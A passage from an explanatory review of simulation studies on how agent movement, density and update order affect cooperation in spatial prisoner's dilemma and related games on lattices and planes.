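With the traditional payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a defector that enters a patch of five tit-for-tat players can exploit each of them once and earn 25 in five rounds. After that, they all defect against it, and it earns 1 a round. If it leaves after the fifth round and the next patch is three rounds away, it averages 25/8, or about 3.1 a round, slightly more than the 3 that cooperators earn from one another. If it stays for a sixth round, its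 average falls to 2.9. If the journey takes four rounds, it averages only 2.8 even if it leaves after the fifth round, which is less than cooperators earn.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published a related model in 1993. Their cooperators end the partnership after a defection instead of retaliating, and the defector has to look for someone else. Longer searches by defectors and longer partnerships between cooperators both favour cooperation.

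With the same payoffs, cooperators can earn more than defectors with shorter partnerships when finding a new partner takes longer. If everyone needs one round to find a new partner, a defector earns 5 every two rounds, or 2.5 a round. While defectors are rare, a cooperator whose partnerships last L rounds on average earns 3L every L + 1 rounds, which is more than 2.5 a round only if L is above 5. If a search takes two rounds, L only has to be above 2.5.

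That same year Alasdair Houston, another biologist, published a short note titled *Mobility limits cooperation*. Ferrière and Michod cite it for the point that survival and movement affect the chance of meeting again, although most models of the time treated that chance as fixed.

### What carries over to the lattice

The model of a defector wandering across a lattice differs from Rover on a grid in most of its assumptions, although the two look similar.

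| Model | Who moves | What a cooperator does after a defection | Where agents are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugatkin and Wilson | Defectors, at a cost in time | Defects when it meets the same partner again | In patches with no positions inside them |
| Enquist and Leimar | Defectors, who must search | Ends the partnership | Not specified; distance enters as search time |
| Ferrière and Michod | Both types, at random | Defects when it meets the same partner again | On a line |
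| Vainstein and colleagues | Both types, at random | Cooperates as before, unless it copies a defector | On a lattice |

Rover has to leave because its victims remember it. On the lattice nobody remembers anything, and a defector could exploit a cooperator indefinitely if the cooperator never switched. The trouble for the defector is that its victims copy it. In the example of the pair, the intruder earned 1.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its only cooperating neighbour had become a defector. It gains by moving on since it has used up its surroundings, though in these models it steps at random and has no idea that a better place exists. (Defectors that learn from experience to roam come closer to Rover.)

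Evaporation cannot occur in the patch models because their cooperators never move. Ferrière and Michod criticized the earlier models for this immobility and for testing only whether established cooperators could resist defectors, not how a few cooperators could become established. In their model, both types move along a line on which every stretch holds two players. Two players meet again only if both survive and end up in the same stretch. The probability w of meeting again therefore follows from the movement, and each type can have its own mobility.

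Some of their results fit the older view. Highly mobile defectors could invade a population of tit-for-tat players, while defectors that moved about as much as the tit-for-tat players could not. But defectors that hardly moved could also invade, and a small cluster of tit-for-tat players could spread among defectors only if the defectors moved more than a certain minimum and the tit-for-tat players moved roughly as much or somewhat more. This contradicts what Enquist and Leimar's two quantities would suggest, since searches and partnerships both last longest when nobody moves.

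Ferrière and Michod explain this by where players meet. A cooperator that leaves the cluster is safe if it is paired with another cooperator from the same cluster. In a simplified calculation for a cluster of 40 players, the chance of this was highest, at about 20 per cent, when players left their own stretch in 92 per cent of rounds. Movement also keeps some tit-for-tat players paired with defectors they already recognise, and those defectors cannot exploit anyone else while they are paired this way.

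Neither advantage helps the simple cooperators on a lattice when agents copy before they move. They cannot recognise a defector, so they cannot keep one occupied without being exploited. If two stray cooperators meet outside the cluster, they form a pair, but the first defector that stops beside them destroys it.

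## How much random movement can cooperators on a lattice withstand?

When agents copy before they move, the amount of movement cooperators can withstand depends mostly on how much of the lattice is empty. The main evidence comes from 2007 simulations by Vainstein and colleagues, which used the copy-the-best rule at T = 1.4 on a 100 × 100 lattice. The simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and varied the density ρ and the mobility m.

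### Densities of 0.7 and 0.9

At a density of 0.7, about 20 per cent of agents end up as cooperators if nobody moves. When agents can move, the number of cooperators falls at first. If m is below about 0.33, the surviving clusters of cooperators then grow, and the share of cooperators levels off above 20 per cent. If m is higher, cooperators die out.

The figure of 0.33 is approximate. Close to it, the time cooperators take to disappear seems to grow without limit. Vainstein and colleagues say that longer runs are needed to determine whether the share of cooperators falls to zero smoothly or suddenly as m rises.

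At a density of 0.9, 52 per cent of agents cooperate if nobody moves. This share falls as mobility m rises, but cooperators survive even at m = 1.

The two densities differ less when movement is measured in steps taken. An agent takes roughly m(1 − ρ) steps per round, which is about one step every ten rounds both at density 0.7 with m = 0.33 and at density 0.9 with m = 1. Agents at density 0.9 therefore never move much faster than the movement rate that eliminates cooperators at density 0.7. Cooperators probably survive at 0.9 partly because agents can't move far, though the estimate is too crude to rule out that crowding also helps them in other ways.

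In this model, one step per agent every ten rounds is already too much movement for cooperators at a density of 0.7, even though most pairs of neighbours stay together from one round to the next.

| Density | Nobody moves | Slight movement | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below 0.59 | Some cooperators survive in isolated groups | Cooperators die out | Cooperators die out |
| 0.7 | 20% cooperate | More than 20% cooperate | Cooperators die out |
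| 0.9 | 52% cooperate | Cooperators survive | Cooperators survive, but fewer than 52% |

In these simulations, cooperators do worse at m = 1 than when nobody moves, at every density that leaves agents room to move. At m = 0.1, they do better than among immobile agents over a broad range of intermediate densities, and best at a density of about 0.75. At very low and very high densities, they do best when nobody moves. Slow populations never cooperate less than fast ones.

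### The jump at zero

At a density of 0.7, the share of cooperators rises as mobility (m) decreases towards zero, but drops to 20 per cent when m is exactly zero. At low density, cooperators die out at any mobility above zero, however small, but some survive when m is zero.

The jump occurs because even a tiny m produces a lot of movement in the long run. At a density of 0.7 and m = 0.0001, an agent takes a step about once in 33,000 rounds. But the lattice holds 7,000 agents, so one of them moves about every five rounds. If the run is long enough, moving agents will disturb every border between cooperators and defectors many times, which never happens when m is zero. The jump is therefore a difference between final states, and a short run at a tiny m would look much like a run without movement.

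In their 2001 simulations, Vainstein and Arenzon found that immobile populations below a density of 0.95 approach their final state exponentially fast. At a density of 0.7 this is bad for cooperators, who lose ground in the first few rounds and can't regain it because of the empty sites around their surviving clusters. A little movement lets the borders of these clusters shift again, and the clusters can recover.

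At low density, cooperators benefit from the same freezing, because no defector can reach their isolated groups.

When the lattice is nearly full, cooperation again does better if agents don't move. The borders between cooperators and defectors that stall there are often ones that defectors would otherwise cross. Empty sites reduce the earnings of neighboring defectors, and a cooperator that moves into one removes this protection for other cooperators. Vainstein and colleagues similarly attribute the fall in cooperation at densities above 0.75 to the lattice having fewer empty sites, which shield some groups of cooperators at lower densities.

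Movement also keeps some agents in a mixed population switching strategies. In the 2007 simulations, wherever cooperators survived alongside defectors, some agents were still changing strategy at the end, and more were doing so at density 0.9 than at 0.7. The share of cooperators can therefore stay steady while many agents switch between cooperating and defecting.

### How clusters absorb drifting defectors

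Restarting a stalled border helps cooperators more than defectors because of what happens when a defector drifts up against a cluster of cooperators.

Suppose a strip of empty sites separates the long, flat edge of a large cluster of cooperators from a group of defectors. If nobody moves, the two sides never play each other and nothing changes. If a defector crosses the strip and stops against the edge, it earns 1.4 while the cooperator it touches earns 3, so it switches to cooperating and joins the cluster.

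The new cooperator sticks out from the edge, which changes things for the next defector to arrive.

- If the second defector stops in the corner beside the new cooperator, it touches two cooperators and earns 2.8. One of the two belongs to the old edge and still earns 3, so the defector switches to cooperation. In this way a whole new row can fill up.
- If it stops directly in front of the new cooperator, it earns 1.4 from an agent that earns only 1, and it keeps defecting. The new cooperator keeps cooperating, because the cooperator behind it earns 4.

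The corner helps the cluster only while 2T is less than 3. Above T = 3/2, the defector in the corner would earn more than 3 and keep defecting, so clusters could still gain single members on a flat edge but could not complete a row.

Vainstein and Arenzon call this growth passive because the cooperators do not have to move. Their later analysis of the same model contrasts it with evaporation. The two can be compared at a single empty site in front of the edge. In any round, the cooperator facing that site and each defector next to it have the same probability, m/4, of stepping into it. If one defector is next to the site, the cluster is as likely to gain a member as to lose one. With two defectors, a gain is more likely, and with none, the cluster can only lose a member.

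This leaves out what happens afterwards. A cooperator that steps out among defectors will probably become one, and a defector that finds a gap in the edge can do great damage, as the collapse of the two-by-two block showed. But the comparison gives one reason cooperators need a fairly dense lattice. At low density, clusters lose members, and few defectors come close enough to be converted and replace them. Vainstein and Arenzon conclude that when density is too low, nothing makes up for this evaporation.

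The mobility m appears in both probabilities, so halving it halves gains and losses alike. This scaling doesn't explain why slow populations cooperate more than fast ones. They probably do so because agents keep copying between moves. At a density of 0.7 and m = 0.01, an agent moves about once in 330 rounds. In that time, cooperators on a flat edge can advance through the defectors they touch, one row per round, until empty sites stop them. At m = 0.33, the edge becomes ragged before the cooperators get far, and defectors along a ragged edge touch more cooperators and earn more.

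### The minimum density

Cooperators die out below a minimum density, which rises with the mobility m. Vainstein and Arenzon found that this minimum seems to approach the percolation threshold as m approaches zero. Their count of the three main encounters at m = 0.01 balanced at a density of about 0.56, which is roughly consistent with this.

The percolation threshold should matter most when agents move very slowly, because the lattice is then nearly static between moves and strategies spread only between agents in contact. Above the threshold, cooperation that starts spreading in one place can continue across much of the lattice, but below it, cooperation soon reaches the edge of a small group and can spread further only when more defectors drift in.

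Vainstein and Arenzon note that cooperators in moving populations can still survive below the threshold when the temptation to defect is lower, because defectors then do less damage to isolated groups.

Slight movement also shifts the best density for cooperators closer to the threshold, as noisy copying does when agents are immobile. At T = 1.4, this density falls from about 0.95 without movement to about 0.75 at m = 0.1.

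### How far the results carry over

The 2007 simulations used only one temptation payoff, T = 1.4. Vainstein and Arenzon showed that when agents copy before moving, movement adds no new values of T at which the ranking of earnings changes, so any T between 4/3 and 3/2 gives the same results. Sicardi and colleagues found that the results also hold when the sucker's payoff is slightly below zero, which makes the game a strict prisoner's dilemma.

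The advantage of slow movement over none is less general. Mangold and colleagues found a similar jump near the percolation threshold when agents learn whether to move. But in *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents*, Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon (2014) later modelled agents on a plane, each playing with everyone within a set distance, and found that slight movement had an advantage over none only when that distance was short. At longer distances, agents have many neighbours, and small steps hardly change who those neighbours are.

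The advantage may also depend on having empty sites and a deterministic copying rule. *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (Gelimson, Cremer and Frey, 2013) uses neither. Every site of its 100 × 100 lattice is filled, so agents can move only by swapping places with a neighbour. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit of 1. Each agent plays about five games in an average lifetime and builds up a record of its payoffs. Neighbours of the opposite type replace it at random, more often the better their own records are.

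Without movement, cooperators took over the lattice if the cost was below about 0.163, and defectors did if it was higher. (On the weak game's scale, this corresponds to a temptation of about 1.2, although the sucker's payoff is then below zero.) An average of half a swap per lifetime lowered this limit only to 0.161. Faster movement lowered it steeply, and even a couple of swaps per lifetime threatened cooperation.

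So slight movement neither rescued cooperators nor harmed them much in this model. That fits the freezing explanation of the jump. With no gaps to stop a border from moving and chance in every replacement, the population has no frozen arrangement for movement to break up. Gelimson and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Raymond Chiong and Michael Kirley in which cooperation rose slightly, but not statistically significantly, at low mobility and fell strongly at intermediate mobility. Faster movement harms cooperators in all of these models, while slight movement helps them only in some.

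Gelimson and colleagues found one small exception. When they put the agents on a line instead of a lattice, half a swap per lifetime raised the cost cooperators could bear from 0.347 to 0.362.

Gelimson and colleagues conclude from their results that cooperators can last only if agents move no faster than they reproduce. They doubt that most natural populations of microbes meet this condition. The 2007 simulations suggest a stricter limit at a density of 0.7. In those simulations, agents have a chance to copy in every round, and cooperators die out once everyone moves about once every ten rounds. The limits are not directly comparable, however, because the temptation was higher in 2007.

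Slight movement can also help cooperators on a full lattice, through a different mechanism. In *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Droz, Szwabiński and Szabó (2008) gave each agent 24 neighbours and made 2 per cent of the agents influential, meaning that others copied them far more readily. The influential agents included both cooperators and defectors, and only they moved, by swapping places with ordinary neighbours.

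An influential agent that moves slowly is soon surrounded by its own imitators. A cooperator earns from each of them, while a defector earns nothing from other defectors. When an influential cooperator meets an influential defector, the defector usually copies the cooperator, and the defector's imitators then do the same. Influential agents rarely meet if they never move, but if they move too fast, they leave their imitators behind and the cooperators lose their advantage.

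At T = 1.15 the result depended on how much less readily agents copied the ordinary players:

| How readily agents copied ordinary players, compared with influential ones | Effect of faster movement by the influential players |
|---|---|
| 2% as readily | Cooperation fell steadily |
| 0.5% as readily | Cooperation rose to a peak and then fell |
| 0.2% as readily | Everyone cooperated over a range of speeds |

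In all three cases, cooperators died out once the influential players moved fast enough.

These limits all apply to agents that always cooperate or always defect until they copy another agent. Very fast movement had the opposite result in *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau, 2024). The simulations started with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players on a full 128 × 128 lattice. Every agent played 2,000 moves against each of its eight neighbours before anyone copied or swapped places, and players made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. The fastest swapping, about 100 swaps per agent between rounds of copying, brought the population close to full mixing, and tit-for-tat players took over the whole lattice.

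Movement could not help the defectors there because it happened only between these long games. A defector exploited each tit-for-tat neighbour on the first move, then faced retaliation on most of the other 1,999.

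## Why does it matter whether agents move before or after they copy?

The limits in the previous section apply to agents that copy before they move. Vainstein and colleagues also ran their 2007 model in move-then-copy order, and cooperators did far better:

1. Every agent plays with its neighbours and adds up its earnings.
2. Every agent tries to step into an adjacent site, succeeding with probability m if the site is empty. It keeps its earnings.
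3. Every agent compares its earnings with those of its new neighbours and adopts the strategy of the highest earner.

Earnings reset to zero after each round. Because rounds repeat, a model in which agents move, play and then copy has the same cycle as one in which they play, copy and then move, but starts at a different point. The results change only when agents move between playing and copying, because they then compare earnings with agents they may never have played.

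### The same step, two outcomes

Suppose two cooperators, A and B, stand side by side in open space at T = 1.4, and each earns 1. A defector, X, stands alone with one empty site between it and A, and earns nothing. A then steps into the gap.

If agents move before they copy, X sees that its new neighbour A earned 1 and switches to cooperation. There are now three cooperators instead of two, and A has a new partner for the next round. If agents copy before they move, A arrives too late for X to copy it. When A and X then play, X earns 1.4, while A earns nothing and copies X, leaving B as the only cooperator.

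Defectors can also benefit from carrying their earnings. A defector that has just exploited one cooperator carries a payoff of 1.4. If it then stops beside a lone cooperator that earned nothing, the cooperator copies it and becomes a defector.

These two encounters would be equally common if cooperators and defectors were scattered at random, since each needs one agent with a single cooperating neighbour and another with none. Cooperators have the advantage because of where the converted agent stands. A defector that becomes a cooperator is next to the cooperator it copied, so the two can earn from each other, whereas a cooperator that becomes a defector is next to another defector, and neither can earn from the other. Most defectors in a region of defectors therefore carry no payoff, and a cooperator that has just left a partner can convert them.

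Moving before copying also helps exploited cooperators escape. In copy-then-move order, a cooperator whose only neighbour is a defector always switches. In move-then-copy order, it may have left that defector before it copies. If the two are alone in open space and step one after the other, they separate with probability 1.5m − 0.875m², which is about 14 per cent at m = 0.1 and 62.5 per cent at m = 1, so more cooperators escape when agents move faster. Sicardi and colleagues add that an escaped cooperator's survival depends on its new neighbourhood, and that at low density it may have no neighbours at all.

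In this order, a cooperator can be worse off if it moves away from its partner, because a cooperator that leaves another cooperator carries a payoff of only 1 and may stop beside a defector carrying 1.4. Vainstein and colleagues' claim that moving away is always good for a cooperator, whatever its partner's strategy, is therefore too strong.

### Where cooperators take over

When agents move before they copy, with temptation T = 1.4 and mobility m = 1, cooperators take over the whole population at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73. When agents copy first, cooperators never take over completely at this temptation, at any density or mobility that Vainstein and colleagues tried.

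| Density | Copy-then-move, m = 1 | Move-then-copy, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |
| 0.24 | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.5 | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.7 | Everyone defects | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.9 | Both strategies survive | Both strategies survive |

The effect of mobility also reverses at some densities. At a density of 0.24, cooperators die out when m is low, but recover from their early losses and take over the population when m is high enough. At a density of 0.7, high mobility eliminates cooperators when agents copy before they move.

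Vainstein and colleagues also tested whether cooperators could invade a population of defectors, starting with just two cooperators placed together. When agents moved before copying, the pair sometimes converted everyone, and did so more often at higher m, unless the lattice was too full for agents to move. Without movement, a pair was too small to invade. This matters for how cooperation could begin, because two cooperators are far more likely to appear together by chance than a large cluster is.

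Even in this order, faster movement helps cooperators only at some densities. At a density of 0.8, the share of cooperators falls as m rises. Vainstein and Arenzon found a similar dependence on density when they varied both T and the sucker's payoff S. The share of cooperators was larger at m = 1 than at m = 0.1 when density was low, but smaller at intermediate densities.

### Why full cooperation ends at 0.18 and 0.73

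Near the lower limit, most agents are alone or in pairs. At a density of 0.18, about 45 per cent of randomly scattered agents would have no neighbour. Vainstein and Arenzon counted the encounters during the first 100 rounds in which a cooperator that had earned 1 met a defector that had earned nothing, and subtracted those in which a defector that had earned 1.4 met a cooperator that had earned nothing. The difference changed from negative to positive at a density of about 0.18, where the final share of cooperators jumps from zero to one. This is good evidence that carried earnings cause the jump.

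The lower limit is far below the percolation threshold, so when agents move before they copy, cooperators do not need a connected cluster of agents across the lattice. Vainstein and Arenzon describe cooperators in this order as actively invading, leaving a cluster and converting defectors elsewhere, whereas clusters grow passively when agents copy before they move.

At densities above 0.73, the main threat to cooperators no longer depends on movement. Defectors with three cooperating neighbours can spread, as they do on a crowded lattice of immobile agents, and there are few empty sites to block them. The share of cooperators falls gradually from one, and both strategies survive. Vainstein and Arenzon again found a pair of encounters whose balance changes sign near the limit, but they note that the balance of other combinations would also change sign there, so the count doesn't identify a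 single cause here.

### When being exploited costs something

Sicardi and colleagues also lowered S below 0, which makes the game a strict prisoner's dilemma, and tested both orders at T = 1.4.

When agents copy before they move, the results stay the same until S reaches −0.2. Below that, cooperators died out at every density and every nonzero mobility tested. This happens because a cooperator on the flat edge of a cluster then earns less (3 + S) than a defector in a corner of that edge (2.8), so clusters can no longer complete new rows.

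Cooperators withstand much larger losses when agents move before they copy. At a density of 0.5, all or nearly all agents still cooperated at S = −2.5. This is because a cooperator needs only a payoff above 0 to convert a defector that earned nothing. With n cooperating and d defecting neighbours, a cooperator earns n + dS, which is above 0 when S > −n/d. On a lattice with four neighbours, the possible values of −n/d are −3, −2, −1, −1/2, −1/3 and 0, exactly the values at which Sicardi and colleagues found that movement adds new transitions.

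When S is below −3, a cooperator with even one defecting neighbour has a negative total payoff. But a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns at least 1, however low S is. Defectors that earned nothing can still copy such cooperators, and once nearly everyone cooperates, few agents are exploited. Sicardi and colleagues therefore expect cooperation at this density to survive at any negative S.

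Sicardi and colleagues found that the weak game behaves like the strict one in this order, and that the share of cooperators is very similar just above and just below S = 0.

They also studied two related games. In the snowdrift game, S is above 0, so being exploited is better than mutual defection. The share of cooperators in a well-mixed population then settles at S/(S + T − 1), or 60 per cent at T = 1.4 and S = 0.6. Immobile agents on a full lattice often cooperate less than this, but moving agents often cooperated more, except at high density. At a density of 0.5, everyone cooperated when S was large, even in copy-then-move order. In the stag hunt, T is below 1, so each player does best when both cooperate, but a cooperator that meets a defector still does worst. At T = 0.9 in copy-then-move order, movement at m = 1 eliminated cooperation at low density but led everyone to cooperate at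 high density. So movement can help cooperators in both games without carried earnings, if the density is in the right range.

### Is the reversal an artefact of carrying earnings?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the reversal does depend on carried earnings. In the later plane model by Vainstein and colleagues, agents move first but play at their new positions before they copy. Slow movement can help cooperators there, and fast movement wipes them out. In the learning study by Mangold and colleagues, agents that move successfully also play at their new sites straight away. When agents in that study could choose between moving and copying their best neighbour, fast populations again ended in defection. Both results resemble those of the copy-then-move lattice.

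The reversal is still more than a programming quirk, because many real organisms keep their gains when they move. An animal keeps the energy from a meal after it walks away, and its offspring compete with the neighbours it has when it reproduces. Gelimson and colleagues give the example of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases molecules that bind scarce iron. Nearby bacteria can absorb the iron whether or not they helped to collect it, and each bacterium does this many times before it divides. Its chance of reproducing therefore depends on all the places where it has been. *Diversity of reproduction time scale promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (2009) likewise bases fitness on both past and current payoffs, and lets offspring inherit part of that fitness.

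The assumption that agents carry their earnings when they move is less plausible when a benefit stays in one place, such as a shared shelter, or when agents imitate what they see. A person who copies a successful newcomer has to know how well the newcomer did elsewhere. The person might judge this from visible wealth, but probably could not see what the newcomer earned in one particular game.

A further problem with the stored-food interpretation is that agents in the 2007 model carry their earnings for one step and then lose them when the round ends. An animal living on stored food would add up its gains over many moves, which is closer to the model of Gelimson and colleagues. Their agents keep an average of all their lifetime payoffs when they swap places, yet faster movement still destroys cooperation.

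The record does help cooperators in one version of that model, where agents stand on a line. At the border between a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, the cooperator and the defector each have one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so the defector earns more. When fitness depended only on the latest game, cooperators always died out. When it depended on the lifetime record, they survived if the cost of cooperating was low enough, because a cooperator that had spent a long time inside its cluster reached the border with high average earnings.

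Fast movement removes this advantage, because both types then meet the same mix of partners and differ only in the cost cooperators bear. The lattice in this model is also full, so exploited cooperators cannot escape to an empty area. These differences probably explain why carrying earnings reverses the effect of movement in one model and not in the other, although the two models also use different copying rules.

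The order of steps also seems to matter less when agents choose where to go. In *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents*, Yu and Helbing (2009) let agents look for the empty site with the highest payoff within five sites of their own. On a 49 × 49 lattice with a density of 0.6 and T = 1.4, swapping the movement and copying steps changed how the population developed, but cooperation spread in both orders.

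The 2007 results show that faster movement does not always favour defectors when agents move at random. But they cover only a narrow range of speeds, because even at m = 1 an agent takes at most one step between playing and copying. It therefore earned its payoff no more than one site away, and its neighbours were often close by in the previous round. If agents took many steps in each round, the population would be close to well mixed, and defection should win even when agents move before they copy.

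## Does the pattern hold when agents move freely on a plane at a set speed?

In the plane model of Meloni and colleagues, every agent travels a set distance v at each step. As in the copy-then-move lattice model, slow populations can cooperate and fast ones defect, but the two models differ in how completely one strategy wins.

Its 1,000 agents start at random positions in a square whose opposite edges join, and each is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. At every step they move, play the weak game with everyone within a distance of 1, and update their strategies by payoff-proportional imitation. Earnings reset before the next move, so this is the copy-then-move order.

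### One strategy takes everything

When agents did not move, cooperators and defectors coexisted. At any speed above zero, every run ended with the whole population playing one strategy. Movement exposes isolated cooperators to defectors, as on the lattice, but it also brings isolated defectors into contact with cooperators they can copy.

Meloni and colleagues therefore measured the fraction of runs that end in full cooperation, over 100 runs for each setting. A value of 0.6 means that 60 runs ended with everyone cooperating and the other 40 with everyone defecting.

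At a density of 1.3, which gives each agent about four neighbours, they found three limits:

- At T = 1.1, every run ended in full cooperation if agents moved slowly. The fraction fell as speed rose, and reached zero at about v = 0.05.
- For slow agents, the highest temptation at which cooperation survived was close to 1.3. Faster agents could withstand less.
- Above a speed of about 0.1, cooperation never survived, whatever the temptation.

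At T = 1.1, cooperators do much better when agents move slowly than when they don't move at all. Amor and Fort (2011), in *Effects of punishment in a mobile population playing the prisoner's dilemma game*, ran the same model with immobile agents, and a little over 20 per cent of them cooperated. At v = 0.01, all agents cooperate. At high temptations, movement removes the few isolated cooperators that survive in an immobile population. The lattice shows a similar jump at zero speed, but on the plane, starting to move can either raise or lower cooperation.

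The exact limits are less certain than the pattern. Amor and Fort also repeated the moving version with the same density and number of agents, and found that cooperation survived up to a temptation of just under 1.2 and a speed of about 0.2. They describe this as good agreement with the original, but their temptation limit is lower and their speed limit is twice as high. At T = 1.1 they still found cooperation at v = 0.1, twice the speed at which it vanished in the original runs. Some runs near the boundary end in cooperation and others in defection, and the two papers may have drawn the boundary differently there. It seems safest to treat the critical speeds as right to within a factor of about two.

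### How fast is "fast"?

Meloni and colleagues attribute the collapse of cooperation to mixing, because fast agents are likely to meet a completely different set of players at each step. But a rough calculation suggests that cooperation collapses at speeds well below those needed for agents to change all their neighbors at each step.

If two agents start close together and each moves a distance v in a random direction at every step, the mean square change in their separation is 2v² per step. After n steps, their separation has typically changed by v√(2n). This equals the interaction range of 1 when n = 1/(2v²), the estimated number of steps that two neighbours stay in range of each other.

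If neighbours are spread evenly over the circle around an agent, the agent loses a fraction of about 0.8v of them at each step.

| Speed | Steps before two neighbours drift apart (estimate) | Neighbours lost per step (estimate) | Outcome at density 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.8% | Full cooperation at T = 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 4% | Cooperation reaches zero at T = 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 8% | No cooperation beyond about this speed at any T |

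Both columns of estimates come from simple geometry, not from the simulations. They differ because agents near the edge of the circle cross it often, and many soon drift back.

Neighbourhoods would change almost completely at each step only if agents moved further than their interaction range, which means a speed above 1. *Contact statistics in populations of noninteracting random walkers in two dimensions* (2021) supports this with simulations in which most contacts lasted a single step when the step was longer than the contact distance. Cooperation on the plane disappears at a much lower speed, 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 if Amor and Fort's limit is the better one.

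The outcome probably depends on how long neighbours stay together compared with how long copying takes. Suppose a cooperator and a defector on the border of a cluster have four neighbours each, two of them cooperators. At T = 1.1 the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 2.2. A cooperator that compares itself with such a defector switches with probability 0.2/4.4, or about 5 per cent. Half its neighbours are defectors, so it takes about 44 steps on average to switch.

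At v = 0.01, two neighbours stay together for more than a hundred times as long as one such switch takes. At v = 0.05 they stay together for four or five times as long, and at v = 0.1 for barely longer than the switch itself. Some switches are much quicker. For example, a defector earning 1.1 that compares itself with a cooperator earning 3 copies it 43 per cent of the time. Even so, a speed that looks slow can be too fast for a cluster, because the agents need many steps to settle who copies whom and their neighbours change in the meantime.

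Copying is much faster under the lattice's copy-the-best rule. At a density of 0.7, cooperators there survived when agents moved about once every ten rounds, even though neighbours changed far faster than on the plane and the temptation to defect was higher. This would be expected if the speed of copying limits how much movement cooperators can withstand, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

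### Density, and the size of the population

Density has a similar effect to speed when agents interact with everyone in range. At T = 1.1 and v = 0.01, cooperation did best at densities between about 0.9 and 3, where agents have roughly three to nine neighbours. At lower densities, cooperators are too spread out to form clusters. At higher densities, each agent plays with so many others that its neighbourhood resembles the whole population. The fraction of runs ending in cooperation fell exponentially above a density of 3 and reached zero at about 7, where an agent has 22 neighbours.

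The favourable range of densities includes this model's percolation threshold, which is about 1.43. The range begins a little below the threshold, perhaps because movement connects groups that are separate at any one moment.

The upper limit is partly an effect of using only 1,000 agents. Vainstein and colleagues' 2014 plane model is the same as Meloni and colleagues' model when agents take up no space. When Vainstein and colleagues increased the number of agents from 1,024 to 4,096 and then 16,384, full cooperation became more common at high density.

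They explain this by the early fall in the number of cooperators, which also happens on the lattice. Here the number is lowest after about 100 steps. In a small population, the few clusters of cooperators left at that point can die out by chance. A large population is more likely to keep at least one cluster, and one can be enough for cooperators to take over.

The speed limits found at density 1.3 may have the same weakness, since they also come from populations of 1,000. If so, a larger population could keep cooperating at speeds somewhat above 0.05. A larger population is unlikely to change the outcome at very high speeds, because mixing leaves no clusters to grow.

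### Agents that get in each other's way

In the main version of their 2014 model, Vainstein and colleagues made each agent a solid disc that cannot overlap another agent's disc. An agent tries to take a step of fixed length in a random direction and stays where it is if another disc is in the way. The rest of the model is the same.

Cooperators and defectors can coexist again when agents have bodies that take up space. With T = 1.1, a step of one-hundredth of the interaction range, and an average of about 11 agents per circle with that range as its radius, cooperators took over the population if the bodies covered less than about 37 per cent of the plane. Above that threshold, both strategies survived, and near it about 85 per cent of agents were cooperators. At the threshold, a body's diameter is a little over a third of the interaction range, so agents are crowded but still have several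 others in range.

This is probably because crowded agents rarely travel far, even though each step is as long as before, so they keep the same neighbours for longer. Lattice agents also block one another, which may be why both strategies often survive there. The all-or-nothing result therefore depends on agents being able to pass through each other, and isn't a general property of movement on a plane.

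Defectors survived in this model only if they formed one connected cluster across the whole system. Isolated groups of defectors of any size either grew until they joined up or died out, but compact clusters of cooperators could last. Vainstein and Arenzon saw the same arrangement on a lattice at density 0.7, with islands of cooperators in a connected network of defectors.

Speed still affects cooperation when agents have physical bodies. Vainstein and colleagues found that when these bodies covered about 28 per cent of the plane, cooperation declined as agents moved faster and eventually disappeared. There was no cooperation at any speed when the interaction range was too short for the agents to form a connected network.

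If agents' bodies are so large that they touch before the agents are within range to play, no games take place and half the population remains cooperators, as with isolated agents on a sparse lattice.

### When an intermediate speed is best

In the model of Meloni and colleagues, the slowest moving populations cooperate most. Some related models have a peak at an intermediate speed instead.

Cardillo, Meloni and colleagues (2012), in *Velocity-enhanced Cooperation of Moving Agents playing Public Goods Games*, kept the movement and copying rules but used a public goods game. Every agent forms a group with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to a common pool in each group they belong to, and defectors contribute nothing. The pool is multiplied and shared equally among the group's members. At a density of 2, groups have about seven members, and in a well-mixed population cooperators lose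 if the multiplier is below seven.

With a multiplier of 5.75, cooperation rose with speed to a peak at about v = 0.02, then fell to zero at about 0.1. This upper limit is close to the one for the prisoner's dilemma. The rise at low speeds may be partly due to the run length of 50,000 steps. By the estimate above, agents slower than about v = 0.003 would keep most of their neighbours for an entire run, so they would behave much like immobile agents. Meloni and colleagues let each run continue until no further change was possible, which gives even very slow agents time to mix.

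Flocking agents also do best at an intermediate speed, but for a different reason. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma Game in Flocks* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2009), 500 agents start in a small square on a plane with no edges and all move at the same speed. Each plays the weak game with its k nearest neighbours, follows the copy-the-best rule, and then turns to the average direction of itself and those neighbours.

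With nine neighbours each, agents cooperated more at speeds of v = 0.005 and 0.01 than when they stood still, at every temptation tested. At v = 0.1 and above, they cooperated less than immobile agents. With 15 or 21 neighbours, speed made little difference to cooperation at a temptation of T = 1.17.

A second model, in Chen, Gao and colleagues (2010), *Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents*, let 1,000 agents play with everyone within a distance R. The effect of speed at T = 1.15 depended on R:

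- At R = 0.1, most agents have no neighbours at the start, and cooperation was highest when nobody moved.
- At R = 0.4, an agent starts with about five neighbours. Cooperation peaked at v = 0.01 and was above the immobile level at every speed tested.
- At larger R, slow movement changed almost nothing.

An agent with a speed of 0.01 and a range of 0.4 covers 2.5 per cent of its range per step. That corresponds to about v = 0.025 in the model of Meloni and colleagues, where the range is 1.

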